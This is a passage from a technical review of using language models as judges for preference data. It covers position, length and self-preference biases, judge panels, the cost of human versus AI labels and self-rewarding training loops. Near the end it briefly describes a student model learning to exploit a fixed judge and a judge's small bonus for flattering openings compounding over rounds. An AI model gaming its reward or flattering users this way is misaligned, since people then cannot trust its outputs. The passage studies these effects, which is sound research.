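Many judges favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 chat comparisons with expert human verdicts. They showed each pair in both orders, so a judge without position bias would choose the first response half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate differed from half by 0.2 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 12.5 points and Qwen 3 8B's by 19.2 points.

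That average may show no bias even if a judge favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others. The flip rate, the share of pairs on which swapping the order of the responses changes the winner, reveals this. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) measured it for four judges on 1,200 pairs each. When the judges had to name a winner, the rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

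Some flips are noise. If a judge picks a given response with probability $q$, independently of the order, its two verdicts disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is at most 50%. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured a flip rate of 55.4% across judges from four families of open models, and 78.8% for Gemma 2. Both rates exceed 50%, so the order itself was changing the verdicts.

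The bias also depends on the task and the prompt. In Norman and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split. On summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 cases in which the same model's verdict depended on the order of the responses. The model chose the second response both times in 794 of these cases and the first both times in one. A published figure for a judge is therefore a poor substitute for a test on the developer's own data.

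The standard correction is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the responses swapped. Lee and colleagues averaged the two probabilities, so a response that gets 0.67 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second is labelled 0.56. For hard verdicts, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, recommends accepting a winner only if both orders agree and recording a tie otherwise. Awuni and colleagues point out that when the verdict changes with the order, this rule removes any real preference along with the position effect. In their experiment, it would turn more than half the pairs into ties. Standard DPO cannot use ties, so a developer who drops them is left mainly with the pairs on which the judge found a clear difference.

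Telling the judge to ignore the order of the responses takes less compute than swapping them, but is not enough. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the prompt included this instruction, and all nine judges still leaned towards option A. Other corrections, which *DIAL* (2026) surveys, retrain the judge or add a position term to the Bradley–Terry model. The position term matters when developers weight judges by how well they separate good responses from bad. In *OSCAR* (2026), Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges by this measure on UltraFeedback, but rose to 15th once the model allowed for position. Part of its apparent poor judgement was therefore position bias, which swapping could have cancelled.

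### Length and style

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether judges still favour long answers. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two responses with the verdict, and the correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including GPT-4o-mini. But in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini pairs with equal content, and it always chose the more elaborate version. It also always chose the version with markdown formatting.

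The two groups measured different things. Xu and colleagues lengthened answers with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no information. When they used obvious filler instead, the judge marked the answers down. Word counts don't distinguish between these two kinds of padding. Differences in quality between real answers can also hide a preference that only decides close cases. The common advice to tell the judge to penalise needless length may therefore address the wrong problem, since this judge already marked down obvious filler but was misled by text that looked substantial.

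To measure the damage this does, Xu and colleagues built answers from true and false statements, so they knew each one's quality, and made some elaborate regardless of quality. Fifteen judges compared 30 answers in pairs, and the task was to find the five that were entirely correct. Counting Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts found only half of them, and correcting for elaboration raised this to 82%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 found all five without correction, although each judged at most three sets of answers. For the biased judges, showing each pair in both orders and taking a vote left the result unchanged at 61%, because swapping the order doesn't change which answer is more elaborate.

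The correction adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the quality of a response, $x$ is 1 if it is elaborate and 0 if not, $c$ is the judge's bonus for elaboration, and $\kappa$ is its bonus for the response shown first. Swapping the order reveals $\kappa$, but ordinary comparisons cannot reveal $c$, because adding 0.5 to the quality of every elaborate response and subtracting 0.5 from $c$ leaves every predicted verdict the same. The comparisons cannot show whether the judge overrates elaborate responses or those responses are better. Xu and colleagues confirmed that 26 times as many comparisons still gave no information about this. A "debiased" score therefore depends on an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated.

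That assumption is sometimes right. The LLMBar test includes adversarial pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. On one group of these pairs, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, while human labellers preferred it 13% of the time. A correction for length and formatting, fitted to human labels, raised the model's accuracy from 58% to 86%. On a set of news summaries where people rated longer summaries higher, a correction not fitted to human labels reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

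A developer can find out which case applies in two ways. The first is to write a terse and an elaborate version of the same answer and have the judge compare them. The quality terms then cancel, leaving only $c$ and the position effect. The second is to use a small set of trusted labels to check whether the correction helps. In 6,000 trials at each sample size, Xu and colleagues' test never switched the correction on where it would have done harm, provided it had at least ten such labels. However, even with 40 labels it detected only 59% of the cases in which the correction would have helped.

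### Self-preference

Judges often vote for their own responses, but a strong model's response may actually be the better one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) allows for this by comparing the score a judge gives its own response with an independent "gold" judgement of the same response. This leaves a second difficulty, because a model that answered a question wrongly will probably also be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them.

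Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for that. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was the worse one and measured the probability that the judge voted for it anyway. Then they put another model's losing answer to the same question in its place, against the same opponent, and measured again. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

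$$\Delta s = s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R)$$

where $s_J$ is the probability that judge $J$ votes for the first of the two answers, $o_J$ is its own answer, $o_K$ the substitute, and $o_R$ the opponent's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, but the excess over the substitutes was just 0.3 points. For Llama-3.3-70B the figures were 65.4% and 23.3 points.

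Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured exceeded this baseline. This excess is concentrated in particular models and tasks, and larger models tend to show more of it. The results for open-ended tasks are less certain than those for mathematics and multiple choice, because other language models supplied the "gold" judgements. Earlier work had proposed having the judge reason before its verdict as a remedy, but this lowered the bias in some cases and raised it in others, notably for Qwen models.

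Judges also favour responses from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare responses from all four, with no judge grading its own text. Comparing different judges on the same responses separates this bias from differences in response quality. Qwen responses won 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference for Yi was also 7.6 points, and the four differences ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, with an average of 6.7. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is less reliable. It made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, because Qwen's responses were the best and Yi's the worst.

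Style may explain part of judges' preference for text from their own model family. Such text was more predictable to the judges, token by token, and controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This is a correlation, so predictability may be a proxy for something else. In preference data, the family effect would cause responses in one family's style to be marked as preferred more often than their quality justifies. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a family that wrote none of the candidates. This does not prevent preference leakage, which occurs later, when the trained student is graded by a model related to the one that generated the data.

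### Repeated votes and panels

Asking a judge many times and taking the majority looks like a general cure for unreliable labels. It works if the votes are independent and each is more likely right than wrong. With 31 votes, each right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{j=16}^{31} \binom{31}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{31-j}$$

For $p = 0.6$ this is about 0.87, so a mediocre judge becomes a fairly good one. But if the worse response is more elaborate, and the judge's bias toward elaboration makes each vote wrong with probability 0.6, the same sum gives about 0.87 for the wrong answer.

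A real dataset contains both kinds of pair. Suppose three quarters are of the first kind and one quarter are of the second, biased kind. A single vote is then right 55% of the time, and a majority of 31 votes is right about 69% of the time, but the share of wrong labels that come from biased pairs rises from a third to about 70%. More votes would bring accuracy closer to 75% but never above it, and at that limit every error would come from a biased pair. Scattered errors partly cancel when a student trains on them, whereas errors that all favour elaborate answers teach it to write elaborately. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias, and repeated voting pushes synthetic data further in that direction.

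A judge's consistency is weak evidence of its quality. Norman and colleagues ran their judges several times on the same items at a temperature of 0, the setting with the least randomness. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with themselves almost perfectly, with reliability of at least 0.95, but had the largest position bias of the judges tested.

A panel of different models should do better, provided that the models make different mistakes. Kohli tested this with nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. From the errors, Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

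$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If the errors were unrelated, nine judges would count as nine. The measured correlation was 0.391, so they counted as 2.18. At that correlation, no number of additional judges could bring the total above 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. Judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. On RewardBench, a set of preference pairs with known answers, the panel scored 92.7% and its best member 95.5%. Choosing models from different companies did not make the errors independent, since the three most closely correlated pairs of judges were all from different companies. Having the judges reason before giving a verdict made their errors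 more alike. Weighting the judges by accuracy hardly helped.

A panel is still useful when there are no trusted labels to show which judge is best, because it protects against choosing a bad one. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on the main task, and the panel beat that average by more than four points. A panel also helps when its members' biases point in different directions. Family preference is the clearest example, since a panel with one judge from each family gives every candidate one vote from a judge biased in its favour. Awuni and colleagues found that moving away from this balance changed 18.5% of the outcomes. A panel helps less when its members share a bias. All five of the biased but otherwise capable judges in Xu and colleagues' experiment favoured elaboration, so a panel of those five would make the same mistake much as a single judge would.

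Developers sometimes keep only the pairs on which every judge agrees. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. Judges that made errors independently would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Accuracy on the remaining items was 63.1%, so unanimity does indicate easier items. But sending only the disputed pairs to people would miss the errors that all the judges share, so people also need to check a sample of the unanimous pairs.

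## Choosing between AI labels and human labels

Voting cannot remove errors that the judges share, so a developer still has to decide how many human labels to buy and which pairs to use them for. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs $1 or more, and sometimes over $10, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. AI labels are a bargain only if the models trained on them are as good as those trained on human labels.

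### The same responses with different labels

Lee and colleagues tested this on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They took datasets that people had labelled and had PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, relabel the same prompts and response pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of the same small model, PaLM 2 XS, by reinforcement learning. Only the labels differed, so the design isolates the effect of the labeller.

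People then ranked the students' answers. The baseline in this table is the student before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI-labelled student against baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human-labelled student against baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI-labelled student against human-labelled student | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between the two kinds of label was statistically significant. Both students wrote longer answers than the baseline, which may have helped them, but both still beat it after a correction for length. For harmless dialogue, people rated each answer separately and judged 64% of the baseline's answers harmless, 76% of the human-labelled student's and 88% of the AI-labelled student's.

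On summaries, PaLM 2 L agreed with the human labels 78% of the time, compared with an earlier estimate of 73–77% agreement between people on the same dataset. This comparison favours the model because the 78% covers only pairs on which the human labeller was confident. With the best prompts, agreement on the dialogue tasks was 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

These figures look low partly because the human labels contain mistakes too. Suppose every pair has a better response, and two people each find it with probability $p$, making their errors independently. They then agree with probability

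$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If two human labellers each pick the better of two responses with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If they agree 75% of the time, $p$ is about 0.85, so even a perfect judge would match a single human label only about 85% of the time.

Agreement with human labels also doesn't reliably predict how good the student will be. PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on only 62.7% of summaries, yet the student trained on its labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time. The large labeller's student did so 71% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy does matter, since a separate comparison of two students favoured the one trained on more accurate labels. But many of the small model's extra errors may have been random enough to cancel out.

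Lee and colleagues also tried direct RLAIF, which drops the reward model and uses the judge's rating of each new answer as the reward. This avoids a problem with reward models, which learn from the student's early answers and become less reliable as the student changes. With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, the resulting student beat the baseline 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. In 60% of summary comparisons, it also beat the student whose reward model had learned from the same small judge. However, the judge has to run throughout training instead of once. The method also produces no preference pairs, so a later audit would need logs of the answers, the judge's prompts and its scores.

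### What a fixed budget buys

Lee and colleagues used the same number of pairs for both labellers, but a developer with a fixed budget can buy far more synthetic pairs than human-labelled ones. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the two sources at equal cost.

The experiment used three student models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and covered helpfulness and summarisation. Each student was first trained to imitate the chosen responses in its dataset, then trained with DPO on the pairs. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model wrote conversations from personas, each with two candidate endings. Qwen3-32B chose between the endings by majority over 32 votes, with the order of the endings randomised.

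| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summarisation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per pair | $1.30 | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The human price is an estimate. Crowdworkers in an earlier Anthropic project cost at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples, and Banerjee and colleagues used the low end of the resulting range of prices per example. Prices between $1.00 and $1.60 led to the same conclusions. But at Lambert's upper figure of $10, $13,000 would buy only 1,300 pairs. Both prices leave out the engineers' time, and a developer who can download a suitable human dataset doesn't have to pay either price.

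Most of the helpfulness gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, the win rates of Llama and Qwen levelled off, and Olmo's fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. Students trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of assistant responses that people compared under written guidelines, stayed close to their untrained level up to $1,000. At $13,000 they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

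On summarisation, training on human data never matched training on synthetic data. Llama reached a win rate of up to 72% with synthetic data, compared with 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen could already summarise before training, with a win rate of 41%. Its win rate fell to 20% after training on 230 pairs of human data, recovered after about 6,000, and reached 53% after 12,000.

Price alone doesn't explain the result on summaries. The $13,000 budget bought 10,000 human pairs. $200 bought about as many synthetic pairs, which were enough to produce most of the synthetic data's gains. A likely cause is that the responses differed as well as the labels. The human dataset contains summaries from 2020, and the students began by imitating the chosen ones, whereas a 2024 model wrote the synthetic summaries. Lee and colleagues changed only the labels, on summaries from the same 2020 dataset, and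 found no difference. The budget study therefore shows which dataset is the better purchase, but not that a model chooses between two summaries better than a person does.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that gains from the synthetic data level off because one small generator wrote all of it and one judge labelled it, so extra pairs add little that is new. They also found that the share of answers that stop mid-sentence is an easily measured warning sign of overtraining. For Olmo on helpfulness, this share rose from 5.5% to 17.5% as the win rate fell. A sudden rise is a reason to run a full evaluation, but a steady share doesn't prove that more training is safe.

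### The bill for judging

Writing the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56, and judging them cost $1,052.67. For summarisation, the figures were $12.64 and $2,111.78. Judging cost more mainly because each pair needed 32 votes from a model four times the generator's size, and each vote included a written justification.

Most of those votes did not change the final label. On helpfulness, the average vote matched the final majority 91.9% of the time, so a single vote per pair would have given about 92% of the pairs the same label and cut the judging bill to about $33. A developer could take a few votes on every pair and buy more only where those votes disagree. The money saved could pay for a second generator or for human checks, either of which is more likely than extra votes to correct an error that the judge makes every time.

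### Mixing the two sources

Buying some of each seems prudent, but a split by dollars produces a lopsided dataset. If a share $\alpha$ of the budget goes to human data, and the prices per pair are $c_h$ for human and $c_s$ for synthetic data, the ratio of human to synthetic pairs is

$$\frac{n_h}{n_s} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{c_s}{c_h}$$

For helpfulness, a human-labelled pair costs roughly 130 times as much as a synthetic one. A team that spends 90% of its budget on human labels still gets about 14 synthetic pairs for every human-labelled pair, and it gets close to equal numbers only if it spends 99% on human labels.

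Banerjee and colleagues tested mixtures of human and synthetic data at $13,000, with splits from 95/5 to 99/1. Nearly every mixture did worse than the better single source, and none beat it on average. For Llama on summarisation, the mixtures scored between 52% and 56%, below both the human data and the best synthetic data. Lee and colleagues had also found that combining human and AI labels gave no gain over human labels alone.

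These experiments give little reason to simply merge two datasets. But neither experiment tested using human labels for the cases the judge is likely to get wrong, which Banerjee and colleagues leave as an open question.

### How far to trust the evaluator

People graded the students in Lee and colleagues' experiment, while the budget study used a language model, gpt-oss-20b, to compare each student's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts. The model came from a different family than the generator and the judge, which lowers the risk that it favoured their style. Two of the study's authors labelled 50 comparisons per task to check its grading.

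The results include Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\text{kappa} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each of the two labellers picks each side. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Labellers | Helpfulness: agreement (kappa) | Summaries: agreement (kappa) |
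|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
| First person and the evaluator | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
| Second person and the evaluator | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |
| The evaluator and a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B | 84% (0.44) | 66% (0.30) |

The last row shows why correcting for chance matters. On helpfulness, the two models agreed more often than the two people did but had a lower kappa. When most comparisons go the same way, labellers often agree by chance, and here chance alone would account for about 71%.

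Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the evaluator agreed with each person about as often as the people agreed with each other. On summaries, that standard is easy to meet, because the people agreed little more often than chance. With only fifty comparisons, a measured 72% is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 83%.

The check could also miss bias in the evaluator. The main finding depends on differences between students, and overall agreement can be high even if the evaluator's errors all favour the students trained on synthetic data. A stronger check would have people label answers from both kinds of student and compare the evaluator's errors on each.

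On summarisation, the students trained on synthetic data may have won partly because they wrote less. The evaluator was instructed to prefer a shorter, cleaner summary to one with exposed reasoning, repetition or excessive length, even if the shorter one covered somewhat less. Students trained on synthetic data wrote 92 tokens on average, and those trained on human data wrote 213. Banerjee and colleagues point out that the synthetic students won with shorter answers, so a preference for length can't explain their success. That argument works for helpfulness, but it doesn't rule out a preference for brevity on summaries. The two human checkers followed the same instructions, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other readers would prefer.

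The finding that a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic data helps a lot is fairly reliable, because the gains were large and appeared in all three model families. How much worse human labels did on summaries is much less certain. The results also may not apply to larger students or stronger generators, as Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge.

### When copying a stronger model is enough

A strong model can supply answers as well as labels, and the answers may be more useful. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examined a common recipe in which student models first imitated answers from GPT-3.5 and then learned from GPT-4's preferences. The second step often raised win rates by more than ten points. But GPT-4 is a better model than GPT-3.5, so the gain might have come from the better teacher rather than from preference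 training.

To separate the two, another experiment used the same prompts but trained students to imitate GPT-4's answers directly, without preference data. For every base model tested, these students matched or beat those trained with the two-step recipe. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preference step added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

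A toy example may explain why. If 100 possible answers to a prompt are ranked by quality, the teacher's might centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher moves the student towards the 80th percentile. Feedback on the student's own answers can only favour the better ones among them, so if none is as good as the teacher's, no label will move the student to that level.

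Under the same model, preferences should help once the student sometimes produces answers better than the teacher's typical one, because a label can then reward those answers. This may be why Olmo's student, which had presumably already learned most of what imitation could teach, gained from DPO when further imitation no longer helped.

In Sharma and colleagues' tests, the model that supplied the preferences also graded the student models. That should have favoured preference training, so the finding that it did not come out ahead is more convincing. However, they warn against applying the result to human feedback. People find it much easier to recognise a detailed, well-informed answer than to write one, so a model can learn things from their preferences that it wouldn't learn from their own answers. A labelling model can often write the better answer itself, and more cheaply than it can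 compare two.

The budget study's win rates are for students that had both imitated the chosen responses and gone through DPO, so they don't show what the preference labels added. Before paying for AI labels, a developer can train one student on the strong model's answers to the same prompts. If that student does as well as one trained with AI labels, the labels are not worth buying.

### What a human label is worth

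"Human-labelled" covers very different kinds of data. The labels in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) come from Reddit scores, not from people asked to compare two responses. The dataset pairs comments on the same post and marks one as preferred if it had a higher score despite appearing later. These scores depend on humour, visibility and local customs as well as helpfulness. In the budget study, training on SHP made all three students perform worse than they did untrained. Restricting the data to four question-and-answer forums, one pair per post and large score differences didn't fix this.

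Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the fault probably lies in the preferences themselves. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. They tried SHP with its original labels and with AI labels, and neither gave a meaningful improvement after correcting for length. New labels should have helped if the labels were the whole problem. Forum comments are probably poor material for training an assistant, whoever ranks them. HelpSteer3 improved students steadily as the budget grew, but it differs from SHP in both its labels and its responses, because the people labelling it followed guidelines and the responses came from assistants.

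Even people who follow instructions may have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They looked for the same behaviour in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100, PRISM (the source of the example about the South African president) and PluriHarms (in which people rate how harmful a prompt is).

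When the same person rated near-identical items twice in PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of cases. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

The overall figure for PluriHarms, 35.7%, overstates the problem because in four of the seven pairs of prompts, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so different scores could be correct. On the three equivalent pairs, 29.2% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes easier than giving a rating, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

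Lambert's rule that human data is noisy but has little bias is the best general argument for paying human labellers, because scattered errors partly cancel in training and a model judge's consistent errors don't. The inconsistencies among raters in PluriHarms challenge this rule. The less consistent half of the raters judged prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

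That doesn't prove the remaining verdicts are right. Someone who rates nearly everything at 100 will look very consistent, which could explain part of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. But their results show that more labels may not average the errors away, and that a developer should have some people rate a few items twice.

The way people work may matter more than the fact that they are people. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had the same annotators clean three comparable sets of preference pairs under different conditions, then measured how much each set improved a reward model's average benchmark score:

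| What the annotators had | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| Also a model's notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also a full protocol, with search engines and language models as tools | 3.2 |

The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the first gain may not be real. Under the full protocol, annotators had to look up factual claims and have a model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. In a related test, cleaning by language models alone added 0.1 points, while cleaning by people added 2.3. These scores are for reward models rather than students, and better judges might narrow the gap. Still, a person's quick opinion on two responses seems to be worth little more than an AI label, but it is worth paying people to check the facts.

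For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommend trained experts who follow strict rules as the standard. In the vitamin D example, a pharmacist would have the advantage of knowing the evidence or looking it up, which matters more than preferring one style of answer to another.

### Sending the hard pairs to people

If only some pairs need a person, the difficulty is finding them. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model for this:

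1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs.
3. A program sorts the pairs by how far the chosen response outscores the rejected one. A large gap means the label fits the general pattern, while a small or negative gap suggests a hard pair or a wrong label.
4. The program flips the labels with the most negative gaps, and people label the doubtful pairs next to them.
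5. The reward model trains again on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the AI labels that look safest. The cycle then starts over.

On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this procedure raised the labels' accuracy against the human labels from 74.7% to 89.6%, with people labelling only 6% of the pairs. On summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with people labelling 7%. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, relabelling a random 6% would correct only about 1.5% of all labels. Even if all 6% were wrong, correcting them would add six percentage points, so most of the improvement on the Anthropic data came from the reward model applying the corrections to similar pairs. Five rounds of the same procedure without any human labels left accuracy almost unchanged.

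The student models trained with DPO ranked in the same order. This table gives their win rates against the model before DPO, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the evaluator and GPT-4o as the AI labeller.

| Labels | Anthropic data | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, plus human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

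The accuracy figures are surprisingly high. An earlier Anthropic paper, which Banerjee and colleagues cite, reported only 63% agreement between labellers on its helpfulness data. By the formula above, even a perfect judge would then match only about 75% of individual labels. The human labels in this experiment must have been more predictable than that, so ordinary crowd labels may need more than 6%.

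The method can also miss the errors that matter most. If GPT-4o always prefers elaborate answers, the reward model learns that preference too, so the mislabelled pairs get large gaps and look safe. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the safest-looking labels at the start, but that sample covers less than 0.1% of the data.

Hard pairs may be hard for people too. Ghafouri and colleagues found conflicting ratings where several reasonable standards applied. For example, a neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model could be seen as balanced or evasive. Sending such a pair to one hurried crowdworker replaces one doubtful label with another. It makes more sense to send people the pairs they can settle with a search, a calculation or professional knowledge, and to decide matters of taste by asking what the developer wants.

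Human labels can also guide the judge. For each human-checked pair that the reward model gets wrong, the *Skywork-Reward-V2* procedure finds up to eight similar unlabelled pairs. The judge then labels these, using the most similar human-labelled pairs as worked examples. This raised the reward model's score by 0.9 points compared with AI labelling without such examples. Direct human cleaning raised it more, but with this method one careful human label can influence many AI labels.

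Two other works treat routing as a budget problem. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling e-commerce data that sends each item to a quick model answer, a model that reasons first, or a person. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) derive a way to divide a fixed budget between asking people for the correct label and asking them which AI output is better, and prove that their estimates approach the best possible precision as the data grows. Neither work tests a chat model's preference data, so they support the general idea but not any particular split.

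For a set of 100,000 helpfulness pairs, AI labels at the budget study's prices would cost about $1,000. Sending 6% of the pairs to people would add $7,800 at $1.30 each, or $60,000 at $10, while having people label everything would cost $130,000 or $1 million. AI labels already save money on routine pairs, and human labels are valuable when people check carefully, so a developer will usually do better with fewer human labels at the higher price. Some of those labels should go to randomly chosen pairs, because the pairs routed to people are the ones that looked doubtful, and their error rate is not a reliable estimate for the rest of the dataset.

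## Feedback loops when training rounds repeat

Most experiments on the cost of labels train a student only once, but developers often run preference training in rounds. After each round, the newly trained student writes the next set of responses, a judge ranks them, and training starts again. This keeps the data on-policy but lets an error in one round affect the data for the next.

Repeated training rounds can create four feedback loops. A model may label its own outputs. A student may learn to exploit a fixed judge. One generation's outputs may become the next generation's training data, which reduces variety. A developer may choose between training recipes using an evaluator related to the model that made the data. A check for one loop can easily miss the others.

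### A model that labels its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model as generator, judge and student. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of how to score an answer, keeping only examples whose scores matched people's rankings. Each round then ran as follows:

1. A separate model, which never changed, wrote new prompts.
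2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored every answer out of five, three times over, and the average became the answer's score.
4. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response, unless their scores tied.
5. DPO on these pairs produced the model for the next round.

Yuan and colleagues ran two training rounds, with 3,964 and 6,942 preference pairs, which raised their model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. GPT-4 was the evaluator, and a small blind comparison by the researchers also found an improvement. The average answer also grew to 2.3 times its earlier length, which they name as a possible factor in the gain. They tried the method in a single setting and did not test safety.

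The model also became a better judge. Before training on any scoring examples, it agreed with human rankings of answer pairs 65.1% of the time. The examples raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-labelling raised it to 81.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from human-ranked data, and the last three points may be partly noise. The wording of the judge's prompt had a larger effect than either the examples or the self-labelling. With a different published prompt, the initial agreement was 26.6% instead of 65.1%.

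Self-labelling did not help with everything. Over the two rounds, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school mathematics and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a set of factual questions. One likely reason is that a model can recognise a clear and thorough answer without knowing whether it is correct.

Later methods try to improve the judge as well as the answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also scores its own verdicts and trains on those scores. Its developers worried that a judge that stops improving would give less useful labels and be easier to exploit. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of its reasoning. Both changes may make the labels more consistent, but the seed examples are still the only information from outside the model.

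A theoretical defence of self-rewarding has the same gap. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that under certain assumptions a poor starting model matters exponentially less with each round. Their reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model already gives it. If that reward goes into the earlier formula for the best possible student, with the current model $\pi_t$ as the reference, the next model is

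$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the odds between two answers. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and the other 40%, it will give the first 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This happens whether or not the first answer is correct, so Fu and colleagues explain why such a model becomes stable and confident, but not why it would become more accurate.

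The warning sign is that a model's scores for its own answers keep rising while its agreement with a fixed set of human rankings does not. Longer answers are a sign that is easier to measure, but they can have harmless causes.

### How a small bias compounds

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a student's answers open by praising the user's question, and that the judge gives these answers a small bonus, $b$, unrelated to their quality. By the same formula for the best possible student, one round of training multiplies the odds of such an opening by $e^{b/\beta}$, which is about 1.65 if $b/\beta$ is 0.5.

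The effect of repeated training rounds depends on the reference model, which the training penalty keeps the student close to. Some methods replace the reference model between rounds. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), for example, uses each round's student as the reference for the next. Others could keep the original model as the reference throughout.

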